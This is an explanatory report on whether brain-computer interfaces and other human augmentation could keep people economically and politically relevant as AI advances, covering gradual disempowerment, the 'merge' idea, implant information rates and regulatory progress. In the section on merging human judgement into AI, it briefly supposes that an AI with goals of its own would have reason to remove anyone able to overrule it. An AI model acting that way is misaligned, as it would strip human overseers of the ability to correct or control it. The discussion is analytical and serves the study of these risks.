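# Whether human augmentation can keep humans relevant alongside advanced AI

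## What augmentation is asked to do, and the argument for it

Human augmentation is any technology that extends a person's abilities beyond the healthy human range, either by changing the body or by coupling it to a machine. The term covers cognitive enhancement, which improves the brain's performance through drugs, stimulation or genes. It also covers brain-computer interfaces (BCIs), devices that record brain activity and turn it into commands, stimulate the brain to put information in, or do both. It also includes a close working partnership between a person and an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Most of today's BCIs are medical, and let people with paralysis move a cursor or a robotic arm. Several prominent technologists want augmentation to keep people relevant once AI can do most of what people do.

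Relevance can be economic or political. People are economically relevant when production depends on their work, so that others gain by paying for it. They are politically relevant when they can affect collective decisions, because rulers and institutions need them or must answer to them. A person can have one kind of relevance without much of the other. For example, a retired voter is politically relevant but has little economic relevance, and a migrant worker who can't vote may be economically relevant but have little political relevance.

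The line between augmentation and ordinary tool use is disputed. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, reserve the word "enhancement" for interventions that alter a person's own functioning. A calculator does not qualify, because it does the multiplication without improving the user's own arithmetic. They add a wider category, intellectual augmentation, for anything that improves a person's decisions or mental performance, whether or not the brain changes. Much of what advocates propose falls only in the wider category. For example, constant access to an AI adviser is closer to using a calculator than to altering the user's own functioning.

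### Why people might lose their influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of the problem. The title refers to the step-by-step loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, the state and culture, without any sudden takeover. Kulveit and colleagues observe that these systems, for all their failures, broadly deliver what people want, and they attribute this to two mechanisms. People steer the systems on purpose, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. People also steer them without trying, because the systems run on human labour and thought. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that the unintended steering matters more, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

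In the economy, the mechanism depends on wages. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US gross domestic product, and about 60% of gross domestic product pays for labour. People earn money because others need their work, they spend it on what they want, and firms produce accordingly. If AI systems do the work, money no longer goes mainly to workers, and firms have less reason to make what workers would have bought. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving and arithmetic, and people could move into more complex jobs. AI may compete for those jobs too.

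Governments depend on their citizens in a similar way. They need people to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers, police and officials. Soldiers and police can refuse orders, and officials have some discretion in applying the law. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which are funded by oil revenue or other outside income and depend less on taxing their people. Such states tend to be more autonomous from their citizens. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would be in much the same position, and automated surveillance and weapons would give it less reason to fear unrest.

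All of this can happen without anyone intending it. A firm that insists on strict human oversight loses ground to one that does not, and a state that relies on human administrators and soldiers falls behind a rival that automates. People also cannot count on one system to correct another. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, households have money again, but they depend on a state that no longer depends on them. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In the milder one, relative disempowerment, people stay prosperous but their share of influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and materials until even necessities become hard to afford.

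This argument rests on mechanism and analogy, and no society has yet tested it. The rentier-state comparison is probably its best empirical support, but even oil states still need human police and soldiers, so it shows what happens when a state's dependence on people weakens, not when it ends. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects on sociological grounds that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse, and describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He argues that real societies interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, and that a technology's path can branch or reverse as a result. This objection counts against the picture of a smooth decline more than against the underlying worry, because Kulveit and colleagues expect people to object and ask what leverage they would still have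 when a strike costs an automated employer nothing.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, gave another reason for doubt in June 2025. He wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that people have a lasting advantage over AI because they are "hard-wired to care about other people" and care little about machines. If he is right, some demand for human work will survive however capable AI becomes, and workers won't need implants to meet it. Both objections, if correct, make augmentation less necessary but no more likely to work.

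Kulveit and colleagues do not recommend augmentation. Their remedies include measuring human influence, limiting what AI systems may own or decide, building faster and more representative democratic processes, and developing AI delegates to advocate for people's interests. Most of these are meant to preserve human influence after human work is no longer needed, whereas augmentation is meant to keep human work needed.

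### From symbiosis to "the merge"

The idea of a tight partnership between people and computers is older than the worry that AI will make people irrelevant. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) hoped that brains and computers would soon work "coupled together very tightly". He had recorded his working hours and found that he spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, through tasks such as finding data, converting units and plotting graphs. Machines could do these tasks, while people set the goals, formed the hypotheses and judged the results.

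Licklider conceded that machines might eventually outdo the brain in most of its functions, and argued only for a "fairly long interim" of joint work. An Air Force study group had guessed that machines would do little militarily significant thinking alone before 1980. He reckoned that this left five years to build the partnership and 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 might be 10 or 500. He also described a less happy arrangement already found in some large control systems, where engineers had aimed at full automation, fallen short, and kept human operators for whatever the machine could not yet do.

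*Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962) set out a research programme for raising people's ability to understand and solve complex problems. Engelbart's "augmentation means" were artifacts, language, methods and training rather than surgery, and he doubted that a person's own intelligence was what limited their effectiveness. His example was an architect who designs a building on a computer screen about three feet across, while a computerised "clerk" calculates distances, redraws the hillside and checks whether sun glare from a window will blind passing drivers. Architects now work more or less like this. They gained from the tools, and they kept their place because their competitors have the same tools and no machine could do the whole job.

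The futurist Ray Kurzweil predicted in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* that humans and computers would essentially merge around 2045, according to Fortune (2026). Elon Musk, whose company Neuralink makes brain implants, gave the idea a defensive purpose. At the World Government Summit in Dubai in February 2017, he suggested that people who want to stay relevant should merge with machines, and said the difficulty was "mostly about bandwidth", particularly how fast a brain can send information out, according to Fortune (2017). The Next Web's *Elon Musk is convinced we need to become machines* (2017) adds that he wanted the interface to solve both the "control problem" and the "usefulness problem". A device could solve one without solving the other, because the control problem is how to keep a very capable AI doing what people want, while the usefulness problem is what people would still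 be useful for.

Altman took up the subject the same year in *The Merge*. He reported that most guesses in Silicon Valley put the date of the merge between 2025 and 2075, and argued that it had already begun, since phones and social media feeds were steering what people did and felt. He wanted a merge because he thought two species that both want to dominate a planet will clash. The Debrief's *Altman’s Merge Labs Joins the High-Stakes Race to Merge Human Minds* quotes the passage, in which he calls a merge "probably our best-case scenario". TechRadar reported that he was still using the word in June 2025, when he wrote that "the merge happens slowly".

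By then Altman was also preparing a company, Merge Labs. It launched publicly in January 2026 with $252 million in seed funding from OpenAI, Bain Capital, the video-game entrepreneur Gabe Newell and others, according to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans*. Three of its founders, Mikhail Shapiro, Tyson Aflalo and Sumner Norman, are brain-computer interface researchers. The other three, Altman, Alex Blania and Sandro Herbig, know one another through the identity-verification project World. The company is exploring ultrasound as an alternative to electrodes deep in the brain, and plans to begin with patients. Norman told Core Memory that restoring lost functions and adding new ones "live on a continuum". Blania expects the work to take many years.

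Altman co-founded Merge Labs while he ran OpenAI, which then invested in it. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) describes him as a founder "in a personal capacity" and announces that the two organisations will collaborate on AI models for the research. Altman thus leads a company whose products might make people irrelevant and has helped found another that could sell them a remedy. This is a good reason to look for evidence from people with less at stake, though it does not refute the case for augmentation.

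Merge Labs' stated purposes are also narrower than the hopes around it. OpenAI writes of human "ability, agency, and experience" and of an easier way to interact with AI. Blania told Core Memory that such a device matters as much as artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities, because it would help people be more creative and understand more. Neither promises that augmented people will keep their jobs or their political power. That claim comes from Musk and from commentators. The newsletter Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap*, for example, presents the "accelerated fusion of man and machine" as one of the breakthroughs people will need to keep a collective grasp on the world.

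### Three meanings of "merging"

Advocates use "augmentation" for at least three different projects. Most of the distinctions below come from *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, an essay in which the blogger niplav collected arguments for and against using BCIs to keep AI systems in line with human wishes.

Merging can mean improving human cognition, so that a person remembers more, reasons faster or grasps harder ideas even when no AI is running. This is the most literal form of augmentation, and it depends on how much a biological brain can improve.

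Augmentation can also mean a faster link to an AI, which is what Musk means by bandwidth. Instructions and answers pass more quickly, but the person's own abilities stay the same. As niplav points out, someone at a keyboard can probably do everything on a computer that a BCI user can do, only more slowly. The benefit is then a constant factor. If an interface makes people twice as effective at supervising an AI system, the advantage disappears once the system is twice as capable. By the same reasoning, a tenfold gain would last a little over three doublings in the system's capability.

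It can also mean putting human judgement into the AI's own decisions. niplav describes several versions. A person might rate possible outcomes, and the AI would search for ways to reach the ones rated highest. A person might do the long-term planning while the AI handled short-term steps, or have the power to override the AI's choices. Each version has problems. The brain may hold no clean list of ultimate values for a device to read, and an AI with goals of its own would have a reason to get rid of anyone who could overrule it. Even a version that worked would leave open how many people the system should consult, and which ones.

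These projects need different technologies and would affect human relevance in different ways, yet advocates rarely specify which they mean. In a 2017 post, Altman wrote that a merge might mean electrodes in the brain or just a close friendship with a chatbot. niplav calls merging "underspecified", could find no written explanation of how it would work, and worried that the company Neuralink rested on a vision with no clearly articulated path to success. Erler and Müller similarly find Musk's reasoning easy to follow up to the claim that people must augment themselves radically or become obsolete, but find it much less clear how the augmentation would happen.

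### The argument in six premises

No advocate has set out the full argument, so any complete version is a reconstruction. An advocate has to accept six claims to conclude that augmentation can keep people economically and politically relevant alongside advanced AI.

1. People keep influence only while others need them. This is the lesson of gradual disempowerment, and it is what makes irrelevance dangerous as well as humiliating.
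2. Augmentation can raise human ability enough to matter. A small gain on a memory test would not change who gets hired or whom a government listens to.
3. It can do so in time. The gains have to reach people before AI has taken over the work, and then keep up as AI improves.
4. The human part of a human-AI team adds more than it costs. A human-AI team is a person and an AI system that produce one result together, and an employer will pay for the person only if the AI alone would do worse or cost more.
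5. The person does the steering. If the AI in effect makes the choices and the person carries them out, the team may prosper without any human having influence.
6. The beneficiaries are still human, and they are most of humanity. A handful of augmented executives would not keep everyone else relevant, and neither would successors so altered that nobody recognised them as people.

The argument needs all six premises to be true. If each had an 80% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all six were true would be about 26%. They are not quite independent, since a larger gain in ability would also make a person worth more to a team, but the calculation shows how quickly confidence falls when moderately likely premises are combined. It would be good news if the premise about need were false, because people could then keep their influence by other means. If any of the other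 five is false, people remain exposed to the danger that the argument began with.

The argument for "merging" with AI depends on what the word means. If it means better cognition, the argument depends mostly on how large the gains are and how quickly they come. If it means a faster link between people and AI, the argument depends on how much people can still contribute. A reply to Musk published in The Conversation in February 2017 argued that people might at first fill gaps in what machines can do, but that as the machines improve there may be less reason to keep a human brain in the loop. niplav likewise expects the human to become the bottleneck once AI passes human ability at most of a task, so that human-AI teams do worse than AI working alone. If merging means building human judgement into the AI, the argument depends on who is in control.

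More modest aims require less of augmentation. One is to buy time, which is what Licklider's interim amounts to. Augmented people would stay useful for some years longer, and societies would use those years to build institutions that protect people whether or not anyone needs their work. Augmentation would have to produce real gains soon, and those gains would have to be worth their cost for a while. Human workers would not have to stay competitive permanently or change so deeply that anyone would doubt they were still human.

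Another aim is better decisions. Scientists, officials and the people who oversee AI systems might understand those systems better and choose more wisely if they could think faster or take in more. This requires that the gains be useful and arrive in time, and that the augmented people do the judging themselves. It doesn't require augmenting most of humanity, or employers who prefer augmented people to machines. niplav cautions that the same devices would also help the researchers who make AI more capable, so wide access to intelligence without more wisdom might bring no net benefit. After collecting the arguments, niplav rated BCI research perhaps 1.5 times as highly as before, but still expected more from work on understanding what happens inside AI systems.

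## How brain-computer interfaces work and how much information they carry

Musk's case for merging with AI assumes that people have more to send to a computer than their fingers can transmit, and that an implant would transmit it. Engineers can test this by measuring the information rate, which is the number of bits per second that a person or device reliably transmits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. With implants, a few people with paralysis have matched the information rate of ordinary mouse users. There is little evidence so far that an implant can transmit information faster than a healthy person's hands and voice.

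### From neurons to cursors and sentences

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes. When someone tries to move a hand, neurons in the motor cortex, the part of the brain that directs movement, change how often they fire, even if a spinal injury keeps the command from reaching the muscles. A given neuron might fire faster when the person tries to move left and slower when they try to move right. A single neuron is an unreliable guide to the intended direction, but the pattern across many neurons indicates it fairly well.

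*High performance communication by people with paralysis using an intracortical brain-computer interface* (Pandarinath, Nuyujukian and colleagues, 2017) describes a test of a complete system with three participants. Silicon arrays of 96 electrodes recorded from the hand area of the motor cortex, and filters picked out spikes and other fast voltage changes near each electrode. A decoder, the software that translates recorded brain activity into a movement, a word or a command, turned these signals into cursor movements. A second algorithm recognised the pattern for a click.

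A decoder learns from examples, and a paralysed person can't supply them by moving. For two of the participants, Pandarinath and colleagues instead had the cursor move on its own while each participant tried to move along with it. The researchers knew where the cursor was heading, so they could match each direction to the neural activity that went with it. Once participants could steer the cursor themselves, the researchers recalibrated the decoder on recordings of that steering.

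The user also learns. According to Tesla Mag, a French site that compiles Neuralink's announcements, new users start by trying to move a hand, and after a few minutes they stop thinking about the hand and just move the cursor. Neuralink's *PRIME Study Progress Update* on its second participant reported that he controlled a cursor within five minutes of connecting the implant to his computer. In October 2026 the company announced that it had pre-trained decoders on 50,000 hours of brain recordings, which may shorten set-up further.

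Speech decoders work on the same principle but use attempted speech instead of attempted hand movements. *Superintelligence, Superintimate*, an essay on AI and neural interfaces, describes a system that Willett and colleagues published in 2023. The system records from 192 channels and counts the spikes on each in 50-millisecond steps. A neural network converts the counts into probabilities for phonemes, the sounds that distinguish one word from another, and a language model finds a likely sentence that fits them. The decoder detects commands to the speech muscles, not private thoughts, which the essay places in other regions of the brain.

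### Where the sensors go

The electrical signal from a single neuron fades within a fraction of a millimetre, so a clear recording requires a sensor close to the cell. Electrodes inside the cortex can record individual neurons, and most of the fastest systems use them, but they also disturb the most tissue. Core Memory notes that deeper implants carry more risk of damage, and that scarring can weaken the signal over time.

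Electrodes can also slip. Neuralink's *PRIME Study Progress Update* (2024) reports that some electrode threads retracted from the brain of its first participant, Noland Arbaugh, in the weeks after surgery. His cursor performance fell from about 8 bits per second to about 2, then returned to about 8 after engineers changed how the software processed the signals. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* reports that only 10–15% of Arbaugh's electrodes were working. Software can evidently compensate for the loss of many electrodes, at least for moving a cursor.

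Electrodes can instead lie on the surface of the cortex without piercing it. Each contact picks up the combined activity of many neurons, so the detail of single cells is lost. This can still be enough for speech. In 2023, Metzger and colleagues used surface electrodes to produce text, a synthetic voice and an avatar's facial expressions, according to *Superintelligence, Superintimate*. The surgeon still has to open the skull and the dura, the brain's tough outer membrane. Placing the electrodes on top of a closed dura lowers the risk of infecting or injuring the brain, but the extra layer weakens and blurs the signal further.

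A device in a blood vessel avoids open brain surgery. Synchron threads its electrodes through a vein until they lie near the motor cortex, where they record through the vessel wall. The main added risk is a clot or blockage. Paradromics' *Think Fast* implies that Synchron's device carries about 1 to 2 bits per second. Paradromics is developing a rival implant that goes into the cortex, so the figure deserves some caution, though one would expect a weaker signal from electrodes outside the cortex.

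Ultrasound could cover far more of the brain than today's implanted electrodes, because it penetrates many centimetres while they reach a few millimetres at most. Merge Labs' co-founder Sumner Norman told Core Memory that it can do so with a resolution of about 100 microns (0.1 mm). A cube of cortex that size holds dozens of neurons, so ultrasound alone can't tell them apart. It also usually detects changes in blood flow, which lag behind neural activity by a second or more.

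Merge Labs hopes to close this gap with proteins that, once inside neurons, would report the cells' activity in a form ultrasound can detect. The company has not explained how it would deliver the proteins. Core Memory presumes that it would use gene therapy, and adds that no current therapy spreads widely enough through the brain and that a dose for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. A genetic change to brain cells would also be hard to reverse. The first devices might sit on top of the dura, so the plan would reduce surgery without eliminating it.

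Another start-up, Bridge Neurotech, wants to read the brain with ultrasound through the intact skull. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘The pieces are finally in place’* that the company is enrolling healthy adults for its first human study, in which the device measures their brain activity during simple tasks. She gives no performance figures.

### Measuring cursor control

The standard test of cursor control shows a grid of squares, highlights one at random and asks the user to select it. Researchers then calculate:

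bit rate = log₂(N − 1) × (correct selections − wrong selections) ÷ seconds

Here N is the number of squares. The formula subtracts wrong selections from correct ones because a typist who hits the wrong key must press another key to delete it. Someone who makes 66 correct selections and 6 wrong ones in a minute therefore averages one net correct selection per second. With eight squares, that pace gives log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits per second. With a 30-by-30 grid, which has 900 squares, it gives log₂ 899, or about 9.8 bits per second.

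The number of bits per selection grows only logarithmically with the number of squares in the grid. Going from eight squares to 900 gives more than 100 times as many choices but only 3.5 times as many bits per selection. Smaller squares are also harder to hit. Researchers choose different grids. *Speech motor cortex enables BCI cursor control and click*, for example, used both 36 and 196 squares. The same score can therefore come from fast pointing at large targets or slower pointing at small ones.

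In a 2017 study by Pandarinath and colleagues, three participants averaged 1.4, 2.2 and 3.7 bits per second on a 36-square grid. Arbaugh reached 4.6 in his first research session with Neuralink and later 8.0, while the company's engineers scored about 10 with a mouse. According to Tesla Mag, Neuralink reported in January 2026 that several participants had reached 8 to 10 bits per second, the range it gave for able-bodied mouse users. One participant, Nick, passed 10 in his first week. The Neuralink figures are the company's own, and its 2024 chart shows each day's peak, whereas Pandarinath and colleagues averaged over their test sessions. The improvement since 2017 is probably somewhat smaller than the raw numbers suggest, but it is still large.

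An interface that lets someone point as well as they could with a mouse does not necessarily let them type as fast as they could with a keyboard. One correct click per second could score 9.8 bits per second on the grid test, but on an on-screen keyboard it would produce only 60 characters a minute, or about 12 words. The participant who averaged 3.7 bits per second in the 2017 study typed about 39 correct characters a minute, or 8 words. The grid test measures how well someone can point at a target the computer has already chosen.

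Paradromics reports a much higher figure, more than 200 bits per second. Its researchers played sequences of tones to sheep and used activity in the auditory cortex to predict which tones the animals had heard. This is good evidence that the hardware can record a lot of information. But the sheep only had to listen, so the result reveals little about how fast a person could form intentions and send them.

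### Text and speech

Information in text has to be counted differently because English is predictable. After a "q" the next letter is almost certainly a "u", so it adds very little information. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) uses an estimate of about one bit per character. By this count, a skilled typist at 120 words a minute produces 10 bits per second, and a presenter speaking at a comfortable 160 words a minute produces about 13.

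Implants remain slower than that. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) describes a decoder that converts attempted finger movements into letters on an ordinary keyboard layout. Participants calibrated it with as few as 30 sentences, and the faster of the two made errors in 1.6% of words. That participant could still speak, according to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*, and so could presumably have dictated much faster than the implant typed. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports that Neuralink's participants also type with imagined finger movements.

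Decoding speech is faster. In 2023, Willett and colleagues published a result in which a woman with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that causes progressive paralysis, communicated at 62 words per minute through a brain implant (Stanford University, *Brain chip helps voiceless patient communicate at 62 words per minute*). The system got 23.8% of words wrong. More recently, a man with ALS used a speech implant from the University of California, Davis, independently for more than 3,800 hours over two years, according to a study in *Nature Medicine* (summarised in The Executive Brief, *UC Davis proves an ALS brain implant can speak with 99% accuracy*).

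The table converts these speeds to a common scale, assuming five characters per word and one bit per character. It does not adjust for errors, so it overstates the speed of the 2023 speech decoder in particular.

| Activity | Words per minute | Bits per second | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended handwriting, implant | 18 | 1.5 | Zheng and Meister |
| Attempted finger typing, implant | 22 | 1.8 | Brown University |
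| Imagined finger typing, Neuralink | up to 40 | up to 3.3 | Tesla North |
| Attempted speech, UC Davis implant | 56 | 4.7 | The Executive Brief |
| Attempted speech, 2023 implant | 62 | 5.2 | Stanford University |
| Skilled typing | 120 | 10 | Zheng and Meister |
| Speaking to an audience | 160 | 13 | Zheng and Meister |

The two speech results suggest that accuracy has improved more than speed, though they come from different people and different tests. Neuralink's goal is 140 words a minute, which would be about 12 bits per second and close to the speed of ordinary speech. Paradromics announced that its first participant had chosen her own words and talked with her grandchildren by phone through its implant, but did not report a speed or an error rate.

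### Whether the brain has more to send

Even a perfect decoder could transmit only what the person has to express. Zheng and Meister reviewed measurements of human performance going back most of a century and concluded that people act, perceive and think at about 10 bits per second. In blindfolded speedcubing, for example, competitors study a Rubik's cube and then solve it without looking. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, and a record holder took in the arrangement in about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second. Competitors tend to spend about as long studying the cube as turning it, but turning should take much longer if the hands were the bottleneck.

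Ten bits per second is a rough average. The measurements Zheng and Meister collected run from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to as much as 50 for recognising objects. One study of speech in 17 languages gives 39, three times the figure for a presenter, probably in part because it counts the predictability of language differently. The spread hardly matters for Zheng and Meister's question of why the senses take in about 100 million times as much information as behaviour puts out. It matters more to a company developing implants, because a threefold or fourfold gain would be worth having, even though it would be far smaller than the leap Musk has in mind.

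Zheng and Meister suspect that the limit comes from how the brain works. People pursue one train of thought at a time, and even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another. Zheng and Meister use the term "the Musk illusion" for the feeling of having far more to express than one can get out. A person could think any of a thousand things in the next second, so all of them seem present at once. They predict that Musk would communicate with a computer through his implant at about 10 bits per second, and point out that he could use a telephone instead.

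This prediction goes further than the data. All the measurements come from people using ordinary bodies, so they can't rule out thought that runs faster than the body can express it. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) makes this objection and treats the speed of any such thought as an open empirical question, but gives reasons to doubt that it is very fast. Someone turning a Rubik's cube makes only a few decisions a second about which face to turn. The rest of the activity goes into gripping, balancing and correcting the movement. More electrodes would record the movement in finer detail, but the person would not make decisions any faster.

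Jiang also cites evidence from evolution. Mammalian brains grew several thousandfold in volume while their rhythms stayed at similar frequencies, possibly because they had to keep time with muscles whose speed barely changed. If so, the brain is unlikely to contain a hidden stream of intentions hundreds of times faster than the body can move. This evidence is indirect, but it is consistent with how the cubers perform.

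In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a reply to Zheng and Meister, Paradromics chief executive Matt Angle accepts that behaviour is slow but denies that a slow interface would therefore be good enough. A speed camera needs a sharp picture to read a number plate, even though the plate contains only a few characters. Similarly, a device may have to record a great deal of neural activity to recover 10 useful bits reliably. Implants with more electrodes would make fewer mistakes, which is a good reason to build them for patients, but they would not raise the limit on what a person can express.

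Angle also objects that people care about more than output. In an imagined carnival game, a player throws a ball into the left hoop after seeing a cat and into the right hoop after seeing a dog. Each throw conveys one bit, but nobody plays in order to convey information. For someone who has lost the use of their arms, moving a robotic arm directly may be worth far more than telling it what to do. A healthy person who wants to stay employable has less to gain from that experience, since they can already move their own arms.

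### Writing into the brain

Devices can also put information into the brain by stimulating neurons. The clearest benefits so far are sensory. Stimulating the cortex can produce feelings of touch, and Jiang cites an experiment in which Flesher and colleagues showed that this feedback improved control of a robotic arm. It lets users feel whether the hand has gripped an object instead of having to judge by sight alone.

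Restoring sight is harder because vision involves so much more information. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, whereas an implant that Angle describes produces 100 tiny flashes of light. In some forms of blindness, the light-sensitive cells of the retina die but the cells that send signals to the brain survive. Surgeons can implant electrodes that stimulate the surviving cells with signals from a camera. Zheng and Meister called this approach unsuccessful in 2024, because the patients remained legally blind and the main companies had gone out of business. Later designs may do better than the devices in use up to then.

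Zheng and Meister would rather have a computer describe a scene aloud to blind people than send them images through an implant, since people extract only a little information from a scene. Angle agrees that spoken description is probably more useful for now, but objects that people who want to see their children's faces won't accept a verbal summary. Both points are reasonable, but neither gives a sighted person a reason to get an implant.

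Memory stimulation comes closer to what advocates of augmentation want. Researchers have stimulated the hippocampus, which the brain needs to form new memories, to help patients retain things they have just seen. This stimulation is meant to strengthen a memory that the brain is already forming. To load a fact that the person has never encountered, a device would also have to supply the content.

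Jiang also considers whether a skill could be transferred by copying a pattern of brain activity from a skilled pianist into a beginner. The pattern would have to suit the beginner's hands, muscles, senses and habits of correcting mistakes, which differ from the pianist's. Years of practice adjust these together as a person learns to play. Stimulation might speed up this process, for example by giving better feedback, but Jiang doubts that it could replace practice. He leaves open whether a device could write facts and abstract concepts directly.

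### What a healthy user would gain

In 2018, Musk said Neuralink's purpose was to overcome "a bandwidth problem", and complained that communicating through one's fingers is "just too slow". OpenAI made a milder claim when it invested in Merge Labs, describing brain-computer interfaces as an easier way to interact with AI. According to Paradromics, Angle likewise expects that implant users will soon "more effectively query and control AI models".

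Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue for halting the development of more advanced AI, favour augmenting people but think that implants won't let them keep up with AI. *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, on the companion site to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that screens already put information from the internet into people's heads, and that the visual system is good at absorbing it. To improve on screens, an implant would have to connect new knowledge to a person's existing beliefs and skills, and scientists are far from understanding the "data format" in which the brain holds them. For output, keyboards, mice and steering wheels are hard to beat.

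The reply is persuasive for healthy people because sending instructions takes so little of their time working with AI. Suppose someone takes 100 seconds to type a request, three minutes to read the answer and five minutes to decide whether it is right. An implant that made typing instantaneous would cut the total time by 17%. Dictation at 160 words a minute would save much of that time without surgery. If The Executive Brief's figures are right, even the UC Davis participant averaged only about 9 words a minute over thousands of hours of use, because people spend most of their time doing something other than talking.

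A better argument for implants than faster typing is that a sensitive device might detect when the user has noticed an error, lost concentration or begun to choose between two options. An AI system could then respond before the user had put any of this into words. Jiang accepts that these signals could help with prediction, but cautions that a word which becomes active in the brain may be only one of several candidates, and that someone may prepare an action and then cancel it. The person therefore still has to confirm what they mean, which takes time. If an AI skipped that step, part of the extra speed would come from the AI guessing what the person meant.

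Convincing evidence that implants outperform ordinary interfaces would come from a trial in which healthy people did the same realistic work with an implant and with their usual keyboard, screen and microphone. They would need equal practice with both and the same predictive software. The implant would have to help them produce more correct work per hour, and continue to do so for months as electrodes shifted and scars formed. If the implant sent information into the brain, participants would also have to learn unfamiliar material faster than by reading and still remember it later.

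Nobody appears to have published such a result. Surgeons have little justification for putting electrodes into a healthy brain to find out, so the first fair comparisons will probably involve devices that need no surgery, whose signals are much weaker. The closest result so far is Nick's score of more than 10 bits per second, but it was compared only with other people's use of a mouse, not with typing or speech, and Nick is paralysed. Musk predicted on 30 October 2026 that Neuralink's implant would outpace the fastest human speech and typing within a few years. Tesla Mag notes that the company itself has not published a date or a figure for this.

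## How far implants have come in clinical trials and regulation

No company can yet sell an implanted BCI in the United States. China has approved one, which helps some people with spinal cord injuries use a hand again. Other companies are still running trials in people who can't move or speak normally because of illness or injury. Healthy users would probably come later, so the pace of medical approval matters to anyone who hopes implants will arrive in time to keep people employable.

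### The American route to market

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices by risk. Its *Regulatory Overview for Neurological Devices* describes three classes, which largely determine how a device can reach the market. A new kind of brain implant normally falls into the highest-risk class.

After laboratory and animal tests, the company needs an investigational device exemption. Shapiro, in *Trial of brain-computer interface device for ALS now enrolling*, describes this as permission to use a device in clinical trials to collect data on its safety and effectiveness. The first trial is usually an early feasibility study with only a few people. FDA guidance from 2021 recommends one for BCIs still under development, to show that the idea works and gather initial safety data. Engineers can still change the design at this stage.

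The company then runs a pivotal trial, which is meant to supply the main evidence of safety and effectiveness for its premarket approval application. *Securing U.S. Leadership in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026), a staff paper from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), estimates that the FDA can take 12 to 18 months to review a new implanted BCI. After approval, the company usually has to keep monitoring patients, and insurers decide whether to pay. Medicare, the US public insurer for older and disabled people, does not currently cover implanted BCIs.

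Neuralink's dates give a rough idea of how long it takes to get from a first human implant to approval. Its first participant received an implant in January 2024, and the FDA allowed a pivotal trial almost three years later. Participants in that trial commit to about 24 months. Neuralink has not announced how many people it will recruit or how quickly, so the estimates here assume that it implants the last participant at the end of 2027. If it waits for two years of data from everyone, it could apply in early 2030 and get a decision in the first half of 2031. If the FDA instead accepts one year of data, approval could come around the end of 2029 or in the first half of 2030.

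NSCEB also puts the chance of approval for new neurological treatments at 5.9% and the average wait at 11.1 years. These figures come from a study of drug development, so they are a poor guide to implants.

Deep brain stimulation is a better precedent. Surgeons place electrodes deep in the brain, and a stimulator sends electrical pulses through them to treat tremor or Parkinson's disease. *Payers, Proof, and Public Trust* (Jha, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the treatment back to the 1970s, when surgeons reported the first implants. Manufacturers at first hoped to treat chronic pain. The FDA approved the treatment for tremor in 1997 and for advanced Parkinson's disease in 2002, and Medicare began to cover it nationally in 2003. Routine insurance coverage thus came about 30 years after the first implants.

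Some of that time went into finding a suitable disease and a reliable way to measure improvement. BCI companies can learn from this experience and may move faster. But researchers have also worked on BCIs for a long time. According to Jha and colleagues, the first long-term implant that let a patient move a computer cursor dates to the 1990s. The BrainGate research consortium began implanting participants in 2004.

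### Where the programmes stand

Neuralink announced on 25 November 2026 that the FDA had approved its pivotal trial, LINK. Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026) quotes the company's claim that this is the first pivotal trial of an implantable BCI in the United States. Neuralink says more than 30 people have received its implant, in feasibility studies in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom.

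The LINK trial is open only to American adults with severe paralysis from ALS. Participants must have little or no hand movement and a reliable caregiver, according to unwire.hk's *Neuralink 腦機試驗獲批 首評估「漸凍症」患者長用操控電腦* (2026). The trial will measure whether they can control digital devices by thought, whether this makes them more independent in daily life, and how safe and reliable the system is over time. The FDA has allowed the trial to run but has not approved the device for sale.

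China's regulator approved NEO, an implant made by the Shanghai company Neuracle, on 13 March 2026, after 36 procedures. Axios' *Brain implants fuel U.S.-China bioscience rivalry* (2026) describes this as probably the world's first commercial approval of a brain-computer interface designed to restore hand movement. Dhawan (2026) reports that NEO is about the size of a coin and has eight sensors that rest on the dura. It controls an air-powered robotic glove for people with spinal cord injuries in the neck. China's health insurance authority gave NEO a billing code within 48 hours of the approval.

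The 36 procedures are not many more than Neuralink had carried out when it got permission to start its pivotal trial. China may accept less evidence, but NEO also poses less risk because its sensors never enter the brain. Its approval is therefore weak evidence that a regulator would soon approve an implant that pierces the cortex. NSCEB attributes China's lead to a coordinated national strategy. That may well be part of the explanation, though the commission exists to advise the US government on keeping ahead in biotechnology.

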